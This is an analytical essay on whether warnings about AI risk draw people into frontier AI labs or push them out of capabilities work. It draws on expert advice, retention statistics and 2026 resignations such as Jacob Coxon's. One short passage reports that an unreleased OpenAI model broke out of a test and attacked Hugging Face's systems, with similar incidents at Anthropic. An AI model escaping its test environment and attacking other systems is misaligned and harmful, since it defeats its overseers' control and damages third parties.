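Before writing its 2023 article, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities. It published the eleven replies without names in *Anonymous advice*. Roughly five favour such work under certain conditions, four mostly warn against it and two say it depends on the project. These replies can't be treated as a poll, because the group was small and chosen partly for its range of views. Readers also can't tell which of the experts worked for a lab.

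Supporters stress career capital, the skills, contacts and reputation that a person can use later. One expert thinks the good from a junior employee's training will probably outweigh the harm from their small contribution to capabilities. That benefit depends on the employee eventually moving to safety work. The same expert warns about people who keep getting promoted in a comfortable capabilities job and never switch.

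Influence from inside a lab is harder to assess. One expert advises employees to spend at least 95% of their time doing their jobs well, because colleagues listen more to high performers, and the rest questioning the company's decisions. Another thinks survival depends mainly on whether the first few labs to build transformative AI can trust one another. They think a capabilities job is worthwhile if the employee can honestly reduce one lab's estimate of the chance that a rival will betray it by about 1%, but that 0.1% may be too little. These figures make the trade-off clear, but no employee could measure such an effect, and an ambitious one could easily believe they were having it when they weren't.

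The main objection is that capabilities work leaves less time for safety work. One expert imagines a safety problem that would take 20 years to solve without AGI to study, or 10 years with it. If humanity has only five years between inventing AGI and someone destroying the world with it, those five years are enough to solve half the problem, and the other half needs ten years of work before AGI arrives. Bringing AGI forward by a year would then remove a year of that earlier work, which nobody could make up later.

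Other experts reply that the harm varies greatly with the type of work. Making large models more efficient to train probably brings AGI closer, while most student projects have little effect. Some safety research also needs more capable models. 80,000 Hours accepts much of this, but thinks people should usually avoid work whose main effect is to speed up AI.

Several experts worry about how working at a lab might change a person's beliefs. One would not be surprised if someone joined a lab to learn, made friends there and came to believe that the risk was overblown, without hearing any argument for this that they would once have accepted. Another has noticed that people at capabilities labs tend to believe alignment will be fairly easy, and suspects that this is partly due to conformity and wishful thinking. Lab employees may also have learned something at work that outsiders don't know.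 The usual advice is to keep friends outside the company, save enough money to leave and write down in advance what would make you quit.

A move from safety to capabilities can begin even before a person is hired. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that encouraged applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try for other jobs instead. In such a case, worry about AI leads a person to apply to a lab, which then steers them towards different work.

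Ellen objects even to safety jobs, because a visible safety team gives a lab credibility that helps it recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, reassure customers and lobby politicians. A commenter added that a recommendation from 80,000 Hours has a similar effect, since people associate the organisation with doing good. Ellen would rather see the whole community refuse these jobs, because together they could send the public a message that one person quietly declining can't. But if worried people all stayed away, the labs would make their decisions without them, and Todd also finds that prospect frightening.

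### Whether someone else would do the work

80,000 Hours isn't convinced by the argument, often used to defend taking a harmful job, that the lab would simply hire someone else. On this argument, if the next candidate would do 95% as much, one person's refusal deprives the lab of only 5% of a researcher's work. But the lab presumably made the offer because it expected that person to do better than the next. High pay and rapid hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent, in which case an extra recruit adds to the total work done. And the candidate who loses the job may join a rival lab, so the industry as a whole can gain nearly a full researcher even when each company had a substitute available.

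One of the eleven experts makes a different argument, that a single person is a tiny part of the field whether or not anyone replaces them. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more would increase the field by 1/6,000. If progress sped up in proportion, the extra person would bring each year's advances forward by about an hour and a half.

But most of those authors weren't building frontier systems. If progress at the frontier depended equally on 500 people, one more would bring a year's progress forward by about 17 hours, and someone ten times as productive as the average would bring it forward by a week. Another expert thinks AI talent is extremely concentrated, with individual top researchers responsible for a large share of progress. So the replaceability argument is weakest for the people the labs most want to hire.

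The argument that someone else would do the job about as well also fits awkwardly with the hope of influencing a lab from inside. To rely on both, a person must be ordinary as a researcher but unusual in their effect on colleagues, which is possible. A commenter on Ellen's post argues that a replacement would do the capabilities work about as well but without the same concern for safety, and that a worried engineer is harder to dismiss than a member of the safety team. However, if workplaces change people as much as some of the experts fear, the engineer may gradually lose some of that concern.

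The expert who gave the 1/6,000 figure says it doesn't apply to large actors such as labs and funders. That exception matters for 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving, because they influence hundreds of careers at once. A lab that could easily replace any one of their recruits might struggle to replace all of them.

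## Hiring and retention at the frontier labs

Probably only a small share of the people at frontier labs got there through a safety fellowship or a careers adviser. Most came from ordinary technology jobs or rival labs, and researchers can trace their moves through public records instead of relying on survey answers. If warnings about AI make a careful lab more attractive, Anthropic should hire and keep people more easily than other frontier labs. It does, but it has also been younger, faster-growing and, more recently, better-paying than its rivals, which may also explain its advantage.

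### SignalFire's figures

The most widely quoted numbers come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks more than 650 million careers. It used public LinkedIn profiles to calculate the share of each company's new employees who were still there two years later. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

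SignalFire's retention rates rely on LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always update. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) mentions two engineers who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without changing their public profiles. SignalFire's method would count both as still working at Anthropic. DeepMind's rate may also be too high. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) says that DeepMind reportedly barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months while paying their normal salaries. Some of them may have kept listing DeepMind as their employer. The figure for Meta covers the whole company, including people who sell advertising, because its AI division has no LinkedIn page of its own.

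The retention gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. Jackson says the figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, and Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, as Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. The group was probably about a hundred people, and two more departures would have put Anthropic level with DeepMind. Chance is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, which had 375 employees in February 2023. But OpenAI's rate was normal for a large technology company. DeepMind's rate was almost as high as Anthropic's even though Google owned it, perhaps because DeepMind had few serious competitors for researchers in Europe.

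SignalFire invests in AI start-ups and writes partly for their founders, so it has a reason to look for lessons in Anthropic's success. In its report, SignalFire credited Anthropic's culture, its flexible working and the popularity of its model Claude with programmers, but didn't mention safety in the section on AI labs. Two months later, SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) called the company's mission its greatest advantage and said most employees stay because they believe in it. SignalFire wrote the article with Nick Lewis, who recruits sales and other commercial staff for Anthropic.

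The article also reports that 88% of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accepted, compared with 95% of those offered commercial jobs. The difference probably arises because engineers have more rival offers, which suggests that acceptance rates depend heavily on competition. If fear of AI were the main attraction, one might expect technical candidates to accept more often, because they understand the technology better.

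### How size alone can produce 8 to 1

A large company will lose more people to a small one than it hires from it, even if the staff of both are equally loyal. Suppose one lab has 4,000 employees, another has 500, and each loses 1% of its staff to the other in a year. Forty people move to the smaller lab and five to the larger, a ratio of 8 to 1.

OpenAI was about 4.4 times as large as Anthropic in early 2023. By Pasricha's figures for late that year, it was 2.6 times as large, with 770 employees to Anthropic's 300. Adjusting the eight-to-one ratio of staff moves for this difference in size, OpenAI's staff were still two to three times as likely to switch as Anthropic's.

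Some of that remaining difference comes from Anthropic's employees being newer. More than 70% of those 300 people had joined within the year, compared with about half of OpenAI's staff. People rarely leave a job they have just started, especially at a start-up, where new employees often have to stay a year to receive any shares.

This calculation assumes that SignalFire counted moves. Its phrase "8 times more likely" could instead mean a rate per employee. In that case, SignalFire had already adjusted for the companies' sizes, and Anthropic's advantage was much larger than the calculation suggests. SignalFire also doesn't say how many people moved, so its ratio could mean 160 people against 20, or 16 against 2.

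As long as the labs can find suitable people, the number of people building frontier systems depends mainly on how many jobs the labs can pay for, and moves between labs affect only who works where. Suppose 16 people leave OpenAI for Anthropic and 2 go the other way. Anthropic gains 14 people and OpenAI loses 14, so the total doesn't change. OpenAI will probably fill the 14 empty jobs, perhaps with people from outside AI, and the total will then rise by 14. But it would have risen by the same number if Anthropic had hired those outsiders instead of OpenAI's staff.

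### Newer figures

SignalFire (2026) finds that the labs have come to resemble big technology companies. Recruiting and personnel, finance, and legal staff make up about 17% of employees across six of them. A retention rate for a whole lab therefore includes many people who have nothing to do with training models. The report gives no new retention rates or figures for moves between labs.

Zeki Data, a British company, avoids that problem by counting only researchers and engineers, leaving out managers, interns and anyone who deals with customers. It used public information to follow 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) published the results in August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. The table compares them with SignalFire's older retention rates.

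| Company | Still there after two years | Hires for each departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) | Not published |
| DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

Most of Anthropic's ratio of 22 hires per departure comes from fast growth, so it isn't good evidence of overwhelming popularity. If every lab lost 10% of its staff each year, a lab growing at DeepMind's rate would hire 3.7 people for each one who left, and a lab growing at Anthropic's rate would hire 16. Anthropic does still seem to keep its technical staff unusually well. Its ratio and growth rate together imply that about 7% of its researchers and engineers left in a year, compared with about 21% at OpenAI. These are rough estimates, because the growth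 rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025.

Zeki also found out where people went when they left DeepMind, which bears more directly on who builds frontier systems. In the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. So at least 60% stayed at companies that build large AI models, and some of the rest joined Microsoft or founded AI start-ups. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for a new company in London. Fear of AI would account for well under 40% of departures even if it explained every move out of the industry.

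Meta's 21% is hard to explain if safety is what draws researchers. Meta has never had much of a reputation for caution, yet it hired almost as many people from DeepMind as Anthropic did. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of new research and engineering hires fell from 49% to under 19% in three years. Anthropic and Mistral gained the most, and Mistral's founders showed no particular fear of catastrophe.

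Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan why people were leaving. They mentioned cash from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic that might soon be worth far more. DeepMind had also moved more of its people to product work and made it harder to publish research. None of these reasons concerns the danger of AI, though five people can't speak for everyone who left.

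### Mission and money

The best evidence that Anthropic's mission keeps people there comes from the summer of 2025, when Meta was offering some AI researchers enormous sums. Amodei refused to match the offers. He said Meta was trying to "buy something that cannot be bought", meaning commitment to a mission, and that some of his employees wouldn't talk to Mark Zuckerberg. Turning down that much money is more persuasive than a recruiter's claims about culture. But Jackson also reports Sam Altman's claim that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. If both men were right, a lab could keep its best researchers without having the strongest reputation for caution.

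Staying at Anthropic may also have been the better financial choice. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. Even allowing for new shares issued in between, an employee's existing shares would have become more than ten times as valuable. Employees couldn't have been sure of that in the summer of 2025, but they had good reason to be optimistic.

Rising share prices explain SignalFire's earlier figures less well. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion to about $18 billion between early 2023 and early 2024, but OpenAI's nearly tripled, so staff at both companies had a reason to stay. Technical success doesn't explain the earliest moves either. Claude became programmers' favourite only in 2024, and in 2023 OpenAI had better models and more money. People who left OpenAI for Anthropic that year took a bigger risk than those who left later,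 and concern about safety is a more plausible motive for them. They may also have wanted to rejoin friends among Anthropic's founders, who had been their colleagues.

By the summer of 2026, Amodei seemed less sure of his recruits. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* cites one unnamed source who said Amodei was concerned that new people were coming for the money and not the mission. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* quotes some of the many jokes this prompted online, along with a more serious point from the engineer Gergely Orosz, that Anthropic reportedly paid more than any other lab. If so, both its mission and its pay now attracted people, and outsiders couldn't tell which had mattered more to someone who joined.

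Amodei's reported worry is consistent with his November essay, in which he said that many recruits had chosen Anthropic for its responsible practices, because the two claims could be true of different people. But recruits also know what he would like to hear. Every candidate has a culture interview, and Lewis says Anthropic will turn away even top people who don't share its mission. The Next Web says interviewers reportedly probe whether candidates are frightened enough of the technology. A candidate who wants the job for its pay therefore has a reason to sound worried.

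Such interviews could also give Anthropic an unusually worried staff even if fear of AI never led anyone to apply. Suppose the same mix of people applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic rejected those who thought the danger was nonsense. Its employees would then be more likely to sign open letters about AI risk, as they were in July 2026. Risk advocacy would have affected who worked at Anthropic by changing what the company looked for in applicants, and the rejected candidates could still have found jobs at another lab.

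Axios reports that some researchers had another reason to join Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026, which was to get shares before either company went public. Some also expected AI to take over much of their own work and wanted to earn as much as they could first. Their belief that AI would soon be very powerful made a lab job more attractive, but they feared losing their bargaining power, not a catastrophe. An advocate who convinced them that AGI was close could have helped the labs recruit them.

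These researchers told Axios that, besides money, they cared about computing power, the freedom to choose their own methods and a say in what gets built. Larger labs can offer more computing power, and careful labs may give worried staff more influence. A lab's concern about safety doesn't always keep people, though. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation, according to The State of AI, and resigned the same year.

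### Leike, Schulman and Karpathy

Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic is the clearest well-known example of sorting. He led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 over the company's priorities and joined Anthropic the same month. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, calls his new job almost identical to his old one, and thinks the move suggests that a safety record could become an important way to attract staff. That is plausible for people like Leike, who had made safety their profession. His move didn't change the total number of staff or safety researchers at frontier labs, but the balance between the two companies changed because OpenAI disbanded his old team.

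John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped develop the training methods behind ChatGPT, followed Leike to Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. His move was a more substantial change than Leike's because it took a leading researcher away from work that improved OpenAI's products. But he left Anthropic after about six months and soon joined Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. In SignalFire's ratio, he would still count as someone who preferred Anthropic to OpenAI.

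Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, did add to the number of people building frontier systems. He left OpenAI in 2024 to start an education company and joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he would help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. He said he expected the next few years at the frontier to be "especially formative" and was excited to return to research and development. He may also have preferred Anthropic for its caution, but he didn't give that as his reason, and his job was to make its models more capable.

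Anthropic's other senior recruits that year included the president of Microsoft's AI platform and a former head of data-centre construction at Meta (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*). The Nobel Prize-winning chemist John Jumper came from DeepMind in June, and two colleagues from his protein-folding project soon followed. DeepMind had been moving most of that project's original team to other work, so they had reasons to leave that were unrelated to Anthropic. If a lab's reputation for being careful helps it recruit the people who build its models and data centres, the reputation makes the lab more capable as well as more careful.

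### What would separate attraction from sorting

A new employee's previous job is the most useful thing to know about them, because it helps show whether they are new to building frontier systems. Anthropic and OpenAI together grew by about 600 people in 2023, and none of that growth can have come from staff moving between them. SignalFire names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the payments company Stripe as the labs' main sources of recruits. An engineer who moves from Stripe to Anthropic is a new builder of frontier systems, unlike one who moves from OpenAI. But public warnings about AI catastrophe attracted that engineer only if he or she would otherwise have stayed away, which we can't tell from a previous employer.

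Knowing which offers recruits declined would help show whether AI safety work attracted people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. An engineer who turned down OpenAI was probably going to join a frontier lab anyway, but giving up a better-paid job at a bank to work on AI safety would be good evidence of that attraction. Anthropic could also find out how many of the roughly 12% of candidates who turn down its technical jobs join a rival, and how many leave AI altogether. LinkedIn doesn't record these refusals, but recruiters often do.

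It would also matter whether the new employee worked on safety or capabilities. Public profiles often don't show this, because OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff". Labs also move people between the two kinds of work, as Anthropic did in November 2026, so a study would have to follow each recruit for several years rather than record only their first team.

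The labs could run a simpler test with records they already have. When Coxon's warning spread in September 2026, some candidates presumably had unanswered job offers. A lab could compare their acceptance rate with that of similar candidates who had decided a few weeks earlier. If the warning deterred people, the rate should have fallen at every frontier lab. If it only sent them to labs they thought more careful, the rate should have risen at some labs and fallen at others. Anthropic's rate would be the hardest to interpret, because its approaching share sale gave candidates a strong reason to accept then.

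## Resignations and warnings by lab staff

Staff who quit a frontier lab because they fear what it is building are the most visible sign of deterrence. Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements from frontier labs since 2023 in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. But some of those who left went straight to another lab, and others left for reasons that had little to do with extinction.

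| Person | Lab and date of leaving | Work there | Stated reason | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Neural networks (capabilities) | To speak freely about the risks | Public warnings, no other lab |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety | OpenAI put products ahead of safety | Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | Chief scientist (capabilities, later also safety) | A personally meaningful new project | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
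| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Safety | A world "in peril" from several crises | Studying poetry |
| Noam Shazeer | Google DeepMind, June 2026 | Joint leader of Gemini (capabilities) | No safety reason reported | OpenAI |
| John Jumper | Google DeepMind, June 2026 | AI for predicting protein structures | No safety reason reported | Anthropic |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining (capabilities) | The labs are racing and acting irresponsibly | Left the industry, plans to warn the public |

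### Hinton, Leike and Sutskever

Hinton left Google ten years after it bought his company. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton had believed general AI was decades away, was now revising that estimate down, and put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He had already discussed the arguments about catastrophe with Nick Bostrom at the Royal Society in London in 2015. The New Yorker reported that conversation, in which Hinton said he carried on with his research because the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He left eight years later, after the technology surprised him. He was also 75 and told the BBC that it was time to retire, so Google might soon have lost him anyway.

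Leike and Sutskever, who together led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned in the same week. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever made no such complaint. Lichtenberg plausibly links his exit to disputes over safety after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, but Sutskever wrote in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

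OpenAI lost two worried leaders that week, but both kept working on advanced AI. Leike took up much the same job at Anthropic, and Sutskever's new company, which is trying to build superintelligence, raised $1 billion before the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026).

### Departures over other things

Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that in his resignation letter he blamed a "whole series of interconnected crises", including bioterrorism, and said he was proud of his work at the company. He left the field, so the labs lost a safety researcher. It is unclear whether fear of an AI catastrophe alone would have made him leave.

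Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week, in a guest essay for the New York Times. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* presents the two exits together as a warning that commercial pressure was overriding safety. Hitzig's essay was about advertising in ChatGPT and compared OpenAI's mistakes to Facebook's. Her resignation over advertising does not by itself show that she believes AI threatens anyone's life.

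Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, says that researchers, particularly from Google, have resigned over safety. The best-known Google departures of 2026 don't fit that description. Shazeer, who helped invent the Transformer, left for OpenAI in June, and two days later Jumper announced he was going to Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) calls both moves "genuine lab-to-lab defections". It says top researchers weigh money, computing power, each lab's chances of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. Fear of catastrophe could affect that last judgment, but Shazeer chose the company that Leike had accused of neglecting safety.

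Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist known for work on why AI systems might seek power, quit Google in protest. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes his campaign, which began in January 2026 after officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people. He first wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the relevant parts of that department, and then tried to prevent a deal with the Pentagon. DeepMind's founders had made a ban on military use a condition of selling to Google in 2014, so he was defending one of the company's original safeguards. But he objected to what people would do with AI, and might have done so even if he had thought extinction impossible.

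### How Coxon came to build AI

Jacob Coxon's case is more informative about deterrence than any of these, because he trained the models himself and then left the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal profile, quotes a former colleague calling him a "normal researcher". He understood the risks about as well as his peers did and had never been their loudest critic.

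He came across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school in Oxford. In 2016 he watched DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at Go and won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He was graduating from Cambridge in 2020 when OpenAI released GPT-3, which he calls "the 'wow' moment". He then joined London's rationalist community, a social circle built around careful reasoning where AI risk had long been a common subject, and lived in a shared house that attracted several future AI insiders. He also tried trading commodities, using statistics to predict energy prices. In 2023 he joined OpenAI through a six-month residency for researchers new to the field.

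Risk advocacy may have helped attract him. He read Bostrom as a teenager, later lived among people who took the subject seriously, and ended up doing capabilities work. But after reading the book he did other things until GPT-3 impressed him. He might well have gone to OpenAI without that influence, since three of his Olympiad teammates also went to work at AI labs. Mathematical talent predicts such a career at least as well as worry about extinction does, although his teammates may have read Bostrom too.

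### Why he left

Coxon was working at OpenAI when Leike and Sutskever resigned, two of the industry's best-known departures. He already knew the arguments about AI catastrophe and noticed safety staff leaving, but this didn't alarm him because he assumed governments would coordinate to slow the technology down if they had to.

In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which, according to CTV News, he considered more cautious than OpenAI and more open about the risks. Up to this point, his worry had affected only which company he did pretraining for.

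In July, OpenAI admitted that an unreleased model had broken out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic soon reported similar incidents. In late August, the evaluation group METR revealed that the OpenAI incident was worse than first understood. Coxon took his concerns to his bosses and considered moving to safety research, but decided that even safety work at Anthropic "felt like being complicit in the race". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, encouraged him to resign.

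He gave a similar explanation to TIME, in an interview that The Bhutanese republished as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. He left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and that nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough. AI's results in mathematics, his own subject, helped convince him that progress was speeding up.

Events inside the labs therefore seem to have been the main reason Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and a conversation with Kokotajlo, an advocate and former colleague, gave him the last push. Kokotajlo's own resignation from OpenAI two years earlier thus contributed to Coxon's. Private persuasion of this kind also helped found the labs, but here it helped lead someone to leave one. Without Kokotajlo, Coxon might have stayed longer or left without saying why.

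His account is more believable because he gave up shares in Anthropic by leaving when he did. Employees have to stay for six months before they receive any, and he told Mills that he left after four. He would have reached six months in November, when the company went public. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which gives him some reason to want Anthropic to do badly. But that doesn't explain his warning, because he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and was if anything harsher about OpenAI.

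His accusation was narrower than many of the headlines. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the researcher called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on the companies, not fake, and said that private firms shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such systems. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. He expected the race to make it do so later, though a colleague who had seen the same events could easily have expected something else.

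Coxon hopes to do work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and tell people what the coming years will look like. If he does, he will have gone from building AI systems at a lab to speaking publicly about their risks, and he will be able to describe pretraining from experience.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Within a day, two senior Anthropic researchers had publicly supported the colleague who had resigned, though neither quit. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

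Fear alone probably doesn't explain who leaves, because the most senior staff should then have gone first. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The second reason is the safer-hands argument, and someone who accepts it can become both more frightened and more determined to stay. Senior staff may also stay because they have more influence and more shares, and Marks's remark isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

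Before he left, Coxon talked to many of his colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry was taking serious risks. He described to TIME an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accepted that the race would happen and tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could. He wrote in the post announcing his departure that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrasing for the press but express fear in private (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

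These people already believe in the danger, so an advocate who wants them to leave would gain little by frightening them further. The advocate would have to persuade them that staying doesn't reduce the danger. Coxon addressed this point when he asked lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan takes this as an appeal to follow Coxon's lead, but taken literally, Coxon asked them only to speak up, which they could do without resigning.

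### Speaking up from inside

Far more lab employees have spoken up than have left. By September, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Lichtenberg notes that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

At Anthropic, 546 employees, about a tenth of the staff, signed within a day. Only three of its researchers are known to have resigned with a public warning in the first nine months of the year: Sharma, Coxon and Joe Benton. Benton, one of Coxon's Olympiad teammates, quit the safety team in August and wrote that humanity might not survive the companies' race. The three make up about 0.05% of the staff, or one for roughly every 180 employees who signed. Even if another twenty resigned quietly for the same reason, the total would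 be only about 0.4%.

The 546 people who signed did not necessarily want to quit. They risked very little by signing, especially after their own leaders had signed, and the statement asked for tools to slow AI down rather than for anyone to stop. Many of them may have seen no conflict between supporting such tools and training the next model. Still, counting only resignations would badly underestimate how many people inside the labs were worried.

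Public warnings and outside contacts can also end in a dispute with an employer. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), a company investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute its account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

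Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break an information policy while doing what they reasonably believe the job requires. Outsiders can't tell how serious the breach was without seeing the messages. What colleagues concluded from the dismissals matters more for who builds frontier systems than the loss of the three researchers. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way people at OpenAI had heard about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, a worried employee there now has more reason to keep quiet or leave.

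### After September 2026

By the day after Coxon resigned, his post had more than 115 million views. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million, and Sharma's about one million in two days. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says that Coxon reached more than 100 million people overnight, but one person can view a post several times. Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's post drew more views because its argument was better. He argues that the public was ready for bad news about AI, since by September most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

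Coxon's warning reached a huge audience, but that audience may have included few people who could leave a lab. No run of similar resignations seems to have followed by early December. The data firm Zeki published its counts of hires and departures in August, too early to show any effect, but they do show that even a large effect would be hard to see in total staff. If the warning had tripled departures from Anthropic and left hiring unchanged, the company would still have hired about seven people for each one who left, instead of the 22 Zeki counted for 2025.

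Outsiders would find it even harder to notice people who decided not to apply or who turned down an offer. The labs' recruiters could compare refusals and withdrawn applications in September with those in the summer, and ask candidates why they changed their minds. An increase might also reflect the hacking incidents, which candidates had been reading about since July.

Money may have delayed some resignations. A worried employee at Anthropic had a strong reason to wait for the share sale in November, and staff of newly listed companies often can't sell their shares for several months afterwards. Some people who decided in September to leave may therefore not do so until 2027. By then they will be rich enough to retire, so it will be hard to tell whether they left because of fear or wealth.

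In November, Anthropic transferred more than 100 technical staff out of capabilities work. This was the largest known move of people out of such work that autumn, and it involved many times the number who have publicly resigned from all the frontier labs over risk. Coxon may have made the transfer easier for Dario Amodei to justify, and Amodei said at the time that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But Amodei attributed his change of mind about slowing down to the same kind of events that had influenced Coxon.

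### Whether the cautious leave first

The usual objection to resigning is that it makes the labs more dangerous. In a hypothetical team of 100 people, 20 are worried enough to argue for delays. Ten of them resign in protest, and the company replaces them from a pool of applicants in which one in ten is equally worried. The team does the same work, but only 11 of its 100 members now argue for delays.

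The economist Albert Hirschman described this pattern in general terms in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, and they would have complained most effectively if they had stayed.

OpenAI's recent history fits the objection. The company broke up its superalignment team after Leike and Sutskever left, and in July 2026 its staff were about a third as likely as Anthropic's to sign the pacing statement. Coxon, who worked at OpenAI until May, told TIME that many more people there than at Anthropic were working just for money or hadn't really thought about the stakes.

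But growth could have produced almost the same result. Suppose nobody leaves the imaginary team, and it grows from 100 people to 500 by hiring from the same pool of applicants. Forty of the 400 newcomers are worried, which brings the total to 60, or 12% of the team, compared with 11% after the protest. OpenAI has hired so many people since 2023 that the staff it had then would now be a small minority even if all of them had stayed.

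The objection also assumes that the people who left had influence to lose. Sutskever sat on the board and voted to dismiss the chief executive, who was back within days. Turner's campaign failed. Coxon raised his concerns with his bosses and concluded that doing so wasn't enough. These examples make insiders look weaker than they are, though, because people who win an argument at work have no reason to resign and write about it. A researcher who persuaded a manager to delay a release would be unknown outside the company.

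People who leave can sometimes achieve more than they could inside. Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement barring former OpenAI employees from criticising the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public in May 2024. When Coxon left, his post prompted Hubinger and Marks, who stayed, to tell a vast audience what they had apparently been telling colleagues for some time.

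The strength of the objection also depends on the job of the person who quits. It is strongest for safety researchers, because the lab loses caution and little else. Coxon was an experienced pretraining researcher and, by his former colleague's description, had never been the one pressing for restraint. His departure probably removed more capabilities work than caution, at least until Anthropic replaced him.

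A researcher could use the July statement to test the objection by matching each named signer with a colleague in a similar job who didn't sign, then checking a year later who still worked at the same lab. If the signers had left much faster, departures would be making the labs' staff less cautious. If both groups had left at the same rate, any drop in the share of worried staff would have to come from hiring or from people changing their minds while working there.
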